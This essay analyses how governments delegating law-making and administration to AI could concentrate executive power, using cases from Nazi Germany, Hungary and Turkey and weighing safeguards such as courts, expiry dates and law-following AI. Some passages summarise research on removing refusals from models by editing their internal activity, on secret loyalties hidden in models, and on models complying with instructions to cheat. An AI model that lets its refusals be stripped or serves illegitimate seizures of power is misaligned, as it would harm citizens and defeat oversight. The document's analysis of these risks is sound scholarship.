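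The agency was under investigation by Diella's first anniversary over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), though investigators may clear it. The report does not show that anyone used Diella for this, but it does illustrate a weakness in Rama's argument, since people with relatives they could favor still have to build and run the software.

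Suppose 20 procurement officers each evaluated some of the bids for a new motorway. A construction company that wanted to cheat might have to bribe several of them, and one might report it. If a single model scored all the bids, the company would need help only from the person who set the scoring rules. That person could decide the contract by slightly changing the weight for "local experience", which would look like an ordinary policy choice. The court's ruling helps by making a human answerable for the result, but that human is the head of government, whose allies may be among the bidders.

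### What officials' freedom to refuse costs

Officials do not always use their discretion well. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the US Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Like the officers in Moscow, she followed her conscience, but she denied people a right that the court had confirmed. An AI clerk would have issued the licences. Officials can also demand bribes, harass minorities or ignore a reform because it would give them more work.

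The calculation with 20 officials leaves out the effect of refusals on lawful orders. If each official refused every kind of order with probability 0.1, only 12% of lawful orders would get through, and routine work such as paying pensions would usually fail. Officials protect the public only if they refuse unlawful orders much more often than lawful ones. If each refused lawful orders with probability 0.001, for example, about 98% of those orders would get through. Real officials distinguish between the two only roughly, and a country whose officials do it badly might lose little by replacing some of them with AI.

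There is also good evidence that automation can reduce theft. In *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied biometric cards used to pay public-works wages and pensions in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The researchers chose at random which areas got the cards first. The cards made wage payments faster and more predictable, and less of the money disappeared on the way. Labourers whose wages had been going to middlemen clearly gained from the loss of official discretion.

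That programme automated payments that the law had already promised to particular people, whereas Robodebt unlawfully automated accusations. A sensible government might therefore let software pay benefits without an official's approval, but require a person to approve any decision to take someone's money, close a business or make an arrest. People would still need a way to appeal decisions about automated payments, since a ruler could starve his opponents by having the software stop paying them.

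Curbing petty corruption also does little about corruption at the top. A procurement system can stop clerks from favouring their relatives while the person in charge of it uses it to favour his own. Corruption might even appear to be falling, because fewer people would report in surveys that they had paid a bribe.

Another objection is that a ruler will always need some people. He needs engineers to run the models, technicians for the data centres and companies to supply the chips. If five engineers had to cooperate and each had an independent 10% chance of refusing, an unlawful order would be carried out 59% of the time, compared with 12% if twenty people had to cooperate and 90% if only one did. Engineers may also be harder to replace than clerks, and a foreign supplier could withdraw its service.

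Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give reasons to think this protection might not last. Sufficiently advanced AI could also do much of the engineers' work, so a leader with access to it would need fewer of them. The remaining engineers could refuse an unlawful order only if they knew it was unlawful, and someone who keeps a data centre running may not know that the software has cancelled a newspaper's licence.

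But the same report gives a ruler reason for caution. If the head of an AI company can hide a loyalty in a system, the ruler who buys it could be the victim. The ruler probably couldn't inspect the model himself, and the experts he asked might work for the company or have trained there. A disloyal engineer could alter the model that handles every order without persuading any colleagues to join her, while a disloyal clerk can obstruct only the orders that cross her desk.

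## Political conditions under which delegation concentrates power

A country could let AI do much of its law-making without giving its leader much more power, as long as other people could see what the system did, refuse its laws and take the work back. Delegation is more likely to concentrate power under six conditions: the executive alone controls the system; the law lets the executive rule by decree; courts and opposition are already weak; parliament understands the technology less well than the government does; a few companies run the systems; and the state no longer employs people who could do the work without AI. Several of these conditions are older than AI, so much of the evidence comes from governments that relied on votes, lawyers and police.

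### Sole control of the system

Even a parliament that set the objective weights itself would not control the system if the ministries still supplied the data. Suppose members insist that the River Bill count small farms' losses double. If the agriculture ministry decides which farms are small, it can set the size limit so low that the doubled weight protects almost nobody. Whoever maintains the model could also use a software update to change which drafts it discards. Members might notice such changes if they could run the model on their own data or compare its forecasts with independent statistics. If the executive controls the model, the data and the goals, members have nothing to check the results against.

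No automated legislature exists to study, and the Emirati cabinet is a poor test because it was already dominant without AI. There is better evidence that elected leaders try to control information and supposedly neutral bodies. Bermeo describes a Turkish law that let the national intelligence agency collect data from any organisation without a judge's permission. In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele recounts how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary attacked the independence of the tax authority and the election commission soon after taking office in 2010. An independent board that set an AI system's weights would be an obvious target for such a government.

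Divisions within the executive can offset this. In his first term as prime minister, from 1998 to 2002, Orbán governed in a coalition, and Scheppele notes that the other centre-right parties did not support his more radical plans. A finance minister from a rival party might similarly refuse to hand over tax records, or ask why last month's forecast had changed.

### Rule by decree

An executive with sole control of the system can get any draft it wants, but it still has to turn the draft into law. In a democracy, the easiest way may be an emergency law that lets ministers issue binding decrees without a vote. Parliaments in Germany and Hungary both passed such laws well before AI could have written the decrees.

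In March 1933 Hitler was chancellor but still needed the Reichstag, the German parliament, to pass ordinary laws. The Enabling Act let his cabinet pass them without it. According to the text in Facing History & Ourselves' *The Enabling Act of 1933*, cabinet laws could deviate from the constitution, set the budget and authorise borrowing. Treaties no longer needed the Reichstag's approval. But the act protected the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber of the German states, as institutions. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Enabling Act* records that it was to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government took office. Hitler also promised to use it only in emergencies.

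The Enabling Act of 1933 required a two-thirds majority. The Nazis kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*. Even without the Communists, Hitler was 31 votes short until he persuaded the Centre Party to support him, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with 109 members absent. If every absent member had attended and voted no, it would still have had 444 of 647 votes, or 68.6%, just over two-thirds. The vote was hardly free, since stormtroopers were in the building, but on these figures the Centre Party's consent mattered more than the absences.

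The promised protections soon failed. In July 1933 the cabinet banned all other parties, and the November election had a single list, which took all 661 seats. The government abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934. German judges did not challenge the act, and the Reichstag, which by then contained only Nazis and deputies who sat as their guests, renewed it twice. It remained in force until the Allies repealed it in September 1945.

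Hungary's emergency law of 30 March 2020 was a response to the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the constitution, the government could declare a "state of danger" and issue decrees that overrode ordinary laws, but each decree lapsed after 15 days unless parliament agreed to extend it. In the new law, parliament gave that agreement in advance for as long as the state of danger lasted. The law set no end date, although parliament could withdraw its consent. It also suspended by-elections and referendums, and made spreading falsehoods that hindered the pandemic response punishable by up to five years in prison. The opposition asked for a time limit, but Orbán's two-thirds majority passed the law without one, by 137 votes to 53.

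Some of the decrees had little to do with public health. One created a special economic zone in Göd, a town near Budapest with a Samsung factory and an opposition mayor. The factory's local business tax then went to the county council, which Orbán's party controlled. An executive could achieve a similar result by changing the weight an AI parliament gives to a particular region.

Parliament ended the authorisation in June 2020, after about eleven weeks. On the same day, it passed a law that let the government declare a medical emergency and again restrict people's rights by decree. The government declared a second state of danger that November. It declared another in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine, and then kept extending that state of danger.

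An end date protects people only if somebody can enforce it. Germany's act lasted twelve years despite its end date, while Hungary's law, which had none, lasted eleven weeks. The two cases differ greatly in other ways, since Hungary's opposition kept its seats and parliament continued to meet.

AI would make decree powers more useful to a ruler because software could write hundreds of decrees a day and have replacements ready before they lapsed. Brazil had a similar problem without AI, as its presidents repeatedly reissued provisional measures until a 2001 constitutional amendment barred them from doing so within the same session of Congress. The same rule would work against decrees written by software if the courts enforced it.

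### Weak courts and a weak opposition

By 2020 Orbán had spent ten years weakening the institutions that might have objected to his decrees. Scheppele calls this method "autocratic legalism", in which elected leaders use their mandates and legal reforms to dismantle the constitutional system they inherited. She takes the phrase from Javier Corrales, who used it to describe Hugo Chávez's rule in Venezuela.

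In 2010 Orbán's party won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. A single two-thirds vote could amend Hungary's constitution, so he was able to replace it. His government took three years to capture the Constitutional Court. The government lowered the judges' retirement age, which opened nearly half of the lower courts' presidencies, and changed parliamentary procedure so that opposition members could not speak on the floor or amend government bills.

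Such changes are hard to recognise because each one can resemble a rule in a healthy democracy. For example, American states draw electoral districts to favour a party, and Germany lets the size of districts vary by up to 15% from the average. Scheppele points out that both countries have other rules that limit the damage, and that a leader who combined the two flaws without those rules could steal an election. Software that monitors foreign law, as the Emirati system is supposed to, could be very good at finding such combinations.

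She also describes how these leaders pressure opponents without jailing them. Opponents lose their jobs, lose benefits on technicalities or face eviction over small violations, and courts seldom treat this as a breach of their rights. At present, somebody has to look for the violations. Software could check every business and household against every rule and find far more violations than any government could pursue, so the executive could choose whom to punish.

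Bermeo's account of Turkey shows how fast an elected government can act with an ordinary majority. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party passed more than 500 laws in his first two years in office. In 2010 a referendum let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more power over judges' careers, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. In 2017 voters approved, by 51% to 49%, changes that let the president issue wide-ranging decrees with legal effect.

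*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021) draws on 16 cases and identifies rulers' control of the legislature as one of three main causes of backsliding, along with polarisation and the small steps that leave oppositions divided and confused. A leader without that control, perhaps because of a small or quarrelsome majority, would have the most to gain from automating the legislature, but would struggle to get members to vote to give up their own jobs. The leader might manage it in small steps or in an emergency, and polls suggest that some voters would welcome it.

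People can also check a government by protesting when courts and parliament have failed, and there is evidence that AI weakens this check. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines police purchases of facial recognition in China. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest, especially in the following quarter. Something else, such as economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists also looked at unrest caused by local weather and got similar results.

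The study again used weather to test whether police purchases of facial recognition reduced unrest. Weather that makes protests more likely led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in those where they had bought little. AI bought by other public agencies made no such difference. This suggests that the police systems reduced unrest, rather than the wealth of the places that could afford AI.

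Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. They studied cameras rather than law-making, in a country whose courts and legislature already did little to restrain its leaders. In later work on trade, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import such technology from China, above all in years of unrest. The importers' institutions tended to get worse around the same time. The technology could have caused this, but a government already cracking down would want to buy it anyway.

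Some countries have recovered from executive aggrandisement. Bermeo considers today's forms of backsliding easier to reverse than the coups that used to be common. In Poland, protests in 2017 led the president to veto two of three bills that would have given the government more control over judges, and the ruling party lost its majority in 2023. *Democracy in Trouble* compares countries where democracy survived a leader's attempt at aggrandisement with similar countries where it did not, and finds that where democracy survived, the leader had made critical errors, including major policy blunders. An executive with good forecasting software might make fewer blunders, but it might make worse ones if the forecasts were skewed towards what it wanted to hear.

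### Parliament's technical capacity

Franklin De Vrieze works at the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad. In an article for the University of Birmingham, he argues that AI will probably shift power further towards executives within a few years unless the other branches of government get similar technology. AI lets ministries analyse large amounts of information and act on it quickly. Members of parliament who can't understand how a system reached a decision will struggle to challenge it. He wants parliaments to adopt AI themselves, train their members and staff, and set rules for its use.

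A government could plausibly gain power over a parliament that has no forecasting model of its own. If the finance ministry's model forecasts that a tax cut will pay for itself, a member without a model can say only that she doubts it. In the early 1970s, the US Congress also relied heavily on the president's budget office for figures. It created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, and presidents of both parties have had to contend with that office's estimates ever since. Nasi's list of AI systems that parliaments use includes Congress's model of how economic growth and the federal budget affect each other.

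De Vrieze gives examples but no measurements, and some countries fit his argument badly. The Turkish parliament refused foreign troops in 2003 without the help of software. The Emirates' Federal National Council cannot block a law, and AI would not give it that power. In Hungary, the ruling party's members had little wish to examine the government's decrees, and better tools would have done little to change that.

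Technical capacity probably helps most in a parliament that already has legal power and some members who want to use it. Those members are usually in the opposition, since the majority can ask its own ministers for information. A parliament that bought excellent software and let only the speaker's office use it would be modern by De Vrieze's standard, but no better at checking the government.

### A few suppliers

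De Vrieze's warning is more convincing for poorer countries, which may come to depend on foreign technology that neither their governments nor parliaments fully understand. He points to Ecuador, Zimbabwe and Serbia, where surveillance systems from Chinese companies helped agencies monitor opponents and journalists with little parliamentary oversight.

An executive that relies on few suppliers could gain power because it would need fewer people to cooperate. If one company ran the drafting system, the tax agency's software and the courts' case files, a leader could put pressure on all three by threatening a single contract. The company might also gain power over the leader. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warn in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) that governments may fail to keep up with private technology, leaving corporations to make decisions that should belong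 to democracies.

Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies benefit from political control. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software products, including products for ordinary commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Such a company has good reason to please the police. But they did not compare places with few and many suppliers, and they found no sign that companies without contracts suffered, so the study provides little evidence on whether concentration among suppliers makes the problem worse.

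Having several suppliers makes it more likely that one will refuse an improper request or tell someone about it. This protection may be weak when they all want the same customer, because a competitor can take any contract that one of them turns down.

### Staff who could take the work back

A new government can cancel a contract in a day, but replacing experienced staff takes much longer. Suppose an agency has cut most of its 1,000 inspectors and replaced them with software, and each inspector can train three new ones in two years, so the number of inspectors can quadruple every two years. If 100 inspectors stayed, the agency can be back to full strength within four years, but if only 20 stayed, it needs about six. In that case, a government with a four-year term would have to depend on its predecessor's software throughout, without the officials who might have refused an unlawful order.

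There is some evidence that governments use AI in place of staff. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and moved towards more skilled desk jobs. They did not test how easily those agencies could have reversed these changes.

Hungary's removal of judges is a better guide to how hard such changes are to reverse, although it did not involve AI. In November 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the sudden cut in the judges' retirement age broke European law. Hungary let the judges return, but those who had led courts could get their old positions back only if these were still vacant, so the government kept much of what it had gained.

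A legislature might be easier to restore than an inspectorate, since parties can find new candidates within weeks and many lawyers can draft a bill. But the new members would inherit thousands of rules that software had written and adjusted to fit one another. If no remaining official understood how the rules worked together, members might keep relying on the old system to predict the effects of changing one.

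### Whether AI itself favours central rule

If AI pushed every state towards central rule, these conditions would matter less, because well-run democracies would drift the same way. Summerfield and colleagues report one such view, that democracy flourished in the twentieth century because the technology of the time favoured decentralised economies and governments. On this view, AI might do the opposite by making it much easier to run a state's bureaucracy from the centre. They also mention commentators who think AI inherently favours tyranny, but describe this as speculation. They expect that careful planning could let AI strengthen democracy instead.

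Nasi argues that AI's effect depends on the society that builds and uses it. A facial-recognition camera can violate people's rights in a country without privacy protections but improve a public service elsewhere. In Taiwan, software called Pol.is helped thousands of citizens find points of agreement on how to regulate Uber, and the government used the results to write its rules. Nasi still concludes that AI is currently making democracy's problems worse, partly by strengthening authoritarian governments. He quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein, who argues that AI lets such governments repress people at lower cost and with less worry about whether their own agents will obey.

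The two views are compatible. AI could make central control easier everywhere, while a country's institutions determined whether a leader could take advantage of it. The Chinese study supports the claim about easier control, but it covers one authoritarian state and can't show what the same cameras would do in a country with strong courts. The trade findings fit Nasi's view better, since the kind of government a country has helps to predict what it buys. But Nasi reviewed other people's research and did not test his argument. In its general form, the argument is hard to refute because people can attribute any outcome to context. It is more useful when it specifies which features of a country matter.

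### Which conditions matter most

The six conditions have very different amounts of evidence behind them. In this table, the best-supported come first.

| Condition | Best evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak courts and opposition | Haggard's 16 cases, with Hungary and Turkey in detail | Most of it concerns governments that did not rely on AI |
| Rule by decree | Germany in 1933 and Hungary in 2020 | Both leaders had already weakened their opponents |
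| Too few staff to reverse the change | Police hiring in China, judges in Hungary | Neither case involved restoring work that AI had taken over |
| Less technical capacity in parliament | De Vrieze's examples, the US Congress after 1974 | Nobody has measured the effect on the balance of power |
| A few suppliers | Chinese companies' gains from police contracts | No comparison between few suppliers and many |
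| Sole control of the system | Reasoning about weights, data and updates | No automated legislature exists to study |

Sole control of the system comes last in the table and has little evidence behind it, but the feared scenario can't happen without it, because a parliament that could inspect and change the weights would still be making the main political choices. The scenario also requires that the system's drafts become law without a free vote, and that no court, opposition or election can undo them. If members could refuse a law, the leader would have to persuade them. If courts and elections worked, judges could strike down his laws and voters could replace him with somebody who would repeal them.

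These three conditions must all hold. A parliament without experts, a single supplier and a ministry without staff are other factors that would make the scenario easier to reach and harder to reverse, but a determined ruler could do without them. Germany in 1933 had rule by decree and no effective opposition, and became a dictatorship without any software. This suggests that a country should worry more about its emergency laws and courts than about how capable its drafting system is.

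The three conditions could also arise years apart. A cabinet might run its own drafting system for a decade while parliament voted on every bill, and few people would see a reason to object. An emergency law could then end those votes in an afternoon, and the cabinet would already have the system it needed to rule without parliament's approval.

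## Safeguards and how they would fare against the scenario

A leader with a loyal majority in parliament can repeal many safeguards with the same votes that pass his laws. A safeguard is more likely to outlast him if repealing it takes more votes than he has, or if it depends on people he does not control, such as judges abroad. Some safeguards fail even while they remain in force, because a majority that always agrees with him can follow them and still give him what he wants.

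### Reserving decisions for people

A constitution could forbid AI to decide certain matters, but somebody has to say which ones. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, separates a legislature's "epistemic functions" from legislative judgment. The epistemic functions are gathering, organising, analysing, comparing and communicating knowledge. Judgment means deciding where the law should go, balancing competing interests, justifying the choice in public and taking responsibility for it. Zamboni thinks AI can help a lot with the knowledge work but would leave judgment to institutions with legislative authority. One of his reasons is that AI depends on the past, whereas legislation shapes the future. A model trained on a century of water records can show that farms have always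 taken most of the river's water, but parliament may be legislating to change that.

Ranking amendments falls between knowledge work and legislative judgment. Suppose members propose 300 amendments to the River Bill, the committee has time to debate 30, and software ranks them by the number of people each would affect. Counting those people is knowledge work. But an amendment to save the only well in a village of 200 might rank 280th, while a member who cared about how badly each person was hurt would put it near the top. Choosing the criterion is therefore legislative judgment, even if software does the counting.

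The ranking's influence also depends on how the committee uses it. If members can debate the amendments in any order, the ranking only informs them. If the committee considers only the top 30, the ranking has eliminated the other 270. Chambers already delegate this kind of choice. In the House of Commons, the Speaker selects which amendments to debate, but members know who made the selection and can complain to him. A committee could keep the software on the knowledge side of Zamboni's line by voting on the ranking criterion, looking at several rankings and letting each party restore a few low-ranked amendments.

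Bresciani (2025) uses a looser test, under which AI in parliament is constitutionally neutral as long as its contributions stay open to public debate. He points out that human experts can be opaque and biased too. But even AI that only supplies information can steer a vote. Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues (2024), in *Report on AI in Parliamentary Context*, singled out models that predict a bill's effects as the current use of AI that could most influence parliaments' decisions. They want these models to be explainable enough for every member to debate the results.

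A simple majority can usually remove a rule reserving decisions for human judgment if it is in parliament's rules of procedure, but removing it from the constitution normally takes more votes. A leader with a loyal majority could leave the rule in place, since his members could satisfy it by approving whatever the system ranked first. The rule would still be worth having, because members who kept their votes could rebel later.

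### Guidelines for parliaments

*Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* (Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze, 2024), published by the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, presents 40 guidelines written by 22 experts from 16 countries. In one, the experts recommend that parliaments use AI to supplement high-level human thinking instead of replacing it, but they knew of no parliament that had put this into practice. In others, they recommend an ethics body inside parliament and control over parliament's data. They also list possible uses of AI, including recommending new laws based on gaps in existing ones. The Emirati cabinet is building a similar tool, but the one the experts describe would belong to parliament.

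Guidelines from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) describe a form of supervision called "human-in-command", in which people consider a system's wider social, legal and ethical effects as well as its individual outputs. The IPU also advises parliaments to name a post or body with the authority to withdraw a system that fails their standards. In October 2024 its assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on AI, democracy and the rule of law, and the Kuala Lumpur Declaration of November 2025 added 13 recommendations (IPU, 2026).

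None of these texts is legally binding. Fitsilis and colleagues class guidelines and resolutions as "soft law", and each parliament decides what to adopt. The IPU has 183 member parliaments, including China's, so a text its assembly accepts unanimously is unlikely to restrict a ruling party much. A parliament can make the advice binding by copying it into its rules of procedure, but a simple majority could usually remove it. The officer with the power to withdraw a system would be a weak check if the ruling party's speaker could dismiss her. Under a loyal majority, the guidelines would mainly give clerks and opposition members a standard to cite.

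### Whether the EU AI Act reaches law-making

The European Union's binding AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. An annex lists the high-risk uses by area. One area is "administration of justice and democratic processes", but the uses listed under it do not include law-making. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* describes two kinds of system, those that help judges or arbitrators research and apply the law and those intended to influence elections or referendums. A program that monitors officials' bills and amendments for informational purposes is outside the election category. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and only a delegated act can change it.

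An AI system that helped a judge apply a rent law to a tenant would normally count as high-risk, but drafting that law would not by itself make a system high-risk, even though the law would affect every tenant in the country.

Fitsilis and colleagues wrote that the Act designates some parliamentary applications as high-risk, but Palmirani and colleagues concluded later in 2024 that it does not. Palmirani worked on both documents. The Commission's examples support the later reading on law-making. A parliament that used AI to recruit staff could still be using a high-risk system, like any other employer.

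Palmirani and colleagues think the Act reasonably covers parliaments as public bodies but gives them few duties. Parliaments must avoid banned practices such as social scoring, disclose some uses of AI to the public, and make sure their staff understand AI. They do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, which they might have to do for a high-risk system.

The Act would have more effect on how a government carried out its laws. Its high-risk list includes systems that decide who gets essential public benefits or judge the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. A provider can't avoid this classification just by adding a human reviewer. These rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

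For the uses it covers, the EU AI Act would withstand a prime minister with a loyal majority better than most national rules, because no national parliament can repeal it. The prime minister would have to persuade other member states and the European Parliament. But national authorities do much of the enforcement, and the government may control them. Court rulings may not fully repair the damage either, as a ruling against Hungary in the EU's court did not fully restore its judges to their posts. The Commission could probably add law-making to the Act's list of high-risk uses, since democratic processes are already one of the areas listed, but this would not protect countries outside the EU.

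### Parliament's own models and staff

In *Artificial Intelligence and Parliamentary Democracy*, Conzutti (2026) sees AI as a way to strengthen parliament against the executive. For this to work, parliament needs its own analysts, models and data. Palmirani and colleagues argue that parliaments must keep full control of the AI they use, and warn about new members inheriting systems from an earlier parliament that they cannot adapt. They also worry that a party with better software and data could gain influence regardless of how many people voted for it. A shared model would therefore have to serve every member.

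The majority could end this safeguard by cutting its budget. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on science. A new majority took over in 1995 and stopped funding the office, which closed the same year.

Rights for parliamentary minorities offer better protection. Germany's constitution obliges the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. A similar constitutional provision could let a quarter of members order a run of the model and publish the results. Only a majority large enough to amend the constitution could repeal it.

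### Several suppliers

A law might require systems from two companies to forecast the effects of each bill, and any disagreement to be made public. Someone who wanted to skew a forecast unnoticed would then have to alter both systems in the same way. But the executive usually signs the contracts, so it could replace an uncooperative supplier with a compliant one without asking parliament. The safeguard might therefore fail even before the leader had a loyal majority. PSA Parliaments, a site run by political scientists, mentions public-interest AI platforms and independent audits among proposed guardrails. A public platform would help only if someone other than the cabinet ran it.

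### Published instructions and logs

Publishing the objective weights would make changes to them visible. In the earlier example, where the executive gave its supporters a weight of 0.8, anyone who saw the weight could calculate that each supporter counted about 2.7 times as much as each opponent. If the weights were labelled by region, a journalist could still work this out, but would also need election results.

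Outsiders would also have to confirm that the published version was the one in use. They could run it on the same data and check that it chose the same law. A log of rejected drafts would help the opposition show that law B had been available when the system chose law A.

The executive could end publication by declaring the system a matter of national security, perhaps without any vote. It could not recall copies that newspapers and universities had already made, so the record up to that day would survive. If publication stopped just before an election, voters might find the timing suspicious.

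### Access to the courts

Publishing the software's weights is not enough to help the farmer whose land dries up. She also needs the right to sue, a judge who can see the logs, and an effective remedy. A constitution could give the same rank as Britain's delegated legislation to every rule that human members had not voted on. Judges could then quash the software's rules even where they could not overturn a statute.

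If a judge struck down a water rule on Monday, the system could issue a reworded one on Tuesday, and the farmer would have to sue again. To prevent this, the court would need to forbid any rule with the same effect, and to suspend the system if the executive kept trying.

A leader can eventually overcome the courts by replacing the judges or changing their powers. Orbán took three years to capture Hungary's Constitutional Court. A delay that long may last until the next election, so courts have some value even against a large and loyal majority.

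### Expiry dates

With an expiry date, the software's power to make rules ends unless parliament votes to renew it, so the executive has to win a vote to keep it in place. A loyal majority can keep renewing it, however. South Africa's constitution makes this harder for states of emergency. A majority of the National Assembly's members can extend one for the first time, but later extensions need 60%. Under that rule, a leader with 55% of the seats would get one extension, while Orbán's 68% in 2010 would have been enough every time. Even a threshold of 80% of those voting would not have stopped Germany's Enabling Act, which won 82.5% of the votes cast while stormtroopers were in the building. High thresholds can protect parliament from a popular party only if members are free to vote as they choose.

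The rules the software has made also need expiry dates. Suppose it wrote 5,000 before its powers lapsed. Ending those powers would change little at first if all the rules stayed in force. But if the rules all expired at once, the country might have no water rules the next day, so members would feel pressure to renew everything. Staggered dates would avoid this, but members who had to review each rule once a year would face about 100 a week and would probably approve them in bulk.

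### AI that follows the law

Developers could also train the AI to refuse authoritarian orders, which would restore some of the protection lost when a government replaces officials with AI. This would protect less well than human officials do, because copies of one model tend to all refuse or all comply.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever employs them and break the law when it suits that person. The threat of prison or dismissal deters human officials but not software, and the people who give the software orders may have legal immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want developers to build in obedience to the law before a government uses the agents. A law-following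 agent would refuse an order to cancel a newspaper's licence without the legally required hearing.

The developer could retrain a law-following AI so that it no longer refuses illegal orders, or the government could buy a different model. If the government has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, it can remove the refusals itself. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal in 13 openly available chat models by editing one pattern in their internal activity, with little damage to their other abilities. Newer models may be harder to alter, but a government has far more resources than a group of researchers. The government would need parliament's consent only if the law required law-following AI, and a loyal majority could repeal that requirement.

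### Developers' rules on power

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. One of the constitution's few absolute limits forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. The company wants Claude to refuse to take part in such attempts, as soldiers and officials have sometimes done. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-use models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

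OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, is less specific about seizures of power. In a 2025 revision, OpenAI said it would not allow people to use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. A cabinet that used the software to bypass elected members might well erode that participation, although OpenAI could also read the phrase as referring only to voters.

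### Whether models refuse

Published rules are weak evidence of what a model does under orders, and few studies have directly tested how models respond to requests to entrench a government. A related experiment gives reason to worry that models would refuse less often than the people they might replace. For *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people and language models act as agents in tasks where lying earned money, such as reporting dice rolls. When told to cheat as much as possible, most of the human agents refused, while the models usually complied. Explicitly forbidding the particular form of cheating made the models more honest. Misreporting dice rolls is much less serious than helping with a coup, and developers may train models more carefully for serious cases.

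Models also differ in how they apply broad principles. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between two values, gave them to twelve leading models, and found substantial disagreement in more than 70,000. A ruler could try the same request on several models until one complied.

A better test would put a model in a simulated cabinet office for several months. It might have to draft a one-year delay to local elections after a flood, then new rules on who can register a party, then another delay. Researchers would measure how far the plan got before the model objected. They would also need to test genuine emergencies, because a model that refused to postpone voting in a flooded city could also do harm.

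### When the abuse is lawful

Law-following AI has a problem in this scenario because the leader can have the law changed. If the automated legislature extends his term and the courts accept it, an agent that obeys the law will follow orders to keep him in office that it would have refused before the extension.

One reply is that the law includes the constitution, treaties and court rulings as well as the latest statute. An agent could refuse to carry out a law that plainly violated the constitution, which would force the leader to change the constitution or capture the courts first. Either step would take time and attract attention, but Viktor Orbán took both in Hungary.

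A developer could instead train the agent to follow the law as it stood on a certain date. The agent would then ignore a captured legislature's later laws, but it would also obstruct an honest parliament that had just legalised something or given more people the vote.

Anthropic's approach partly avoids the problem by letting Claude consider what checks and balances are for, even where current law does not require them. The drawback is that the model has to make political judgments. For example, a model asked to draft decrees under Hungary's 2020 emergency law might have judged them to be a lawful response to a real pandemic or a step towards rule without parliament. Legal scholars could argue for either view, and a mistake in either direction would be serious.

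### Who writes the refusal rules

If a model refuses lawful requests, its developer gains a say over what governments can do. A similar issue arose in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department, which showed how quickly an executive can turn to another supplier. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked much of the government's action against Anthropic. The dispute concerned the terms of use more than Claude's training, but both raise the objection that an unelected company should not limit an elected government.

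AI companies can reply that declining a job is different from governing. A printer who won't print a decree has not repealed it, and the government can go elsewhere. This argument is convincing as long as the government has other suppliers and enough officials to do the work without AI. In a country where one model wrote the laws and ran the ministries, the model's refusal would amount to a veto.

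Another proposed safeguard is to have the public write the rules. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) applies this idea to any AI that exercises authority over people, whether a government or a company runs it. The paper examines Anthropic's training method, which rewards a model for answers that fit a written list of principles. Abiri thinks the list makes a system's general aims easier to debate, but he finds two "deficits" in it. People still can't see how the model reached a particular decision, and the principles were chosen by a private company that is neither part of the political community that has to live with them nor accountable to it.

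Abiri therefore proposes that citizens draft an AI constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would be required, or given strong incentives, to use it in training all the most advanced models in that jurisdiction. "AI courts" would decide difficult cases, and developers would use the rulings as further training examples. He calls this a thought experiment because it assumes that AI will transform power relationships and that training on written principles works as its developers claim.

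The proposal addresses the complaint about private power better than the complaint about captured legislatures. A leader with a loyal majority could appoint the drafting commission, choose the judges of the AI courts and declare the result the will of the people. He would then control one text that every advanced model in the country had to follow, and differences between companies' rules would no longer hinder him. Requiring a referendum to change the text would slow him down, although such leaders often win referendums.

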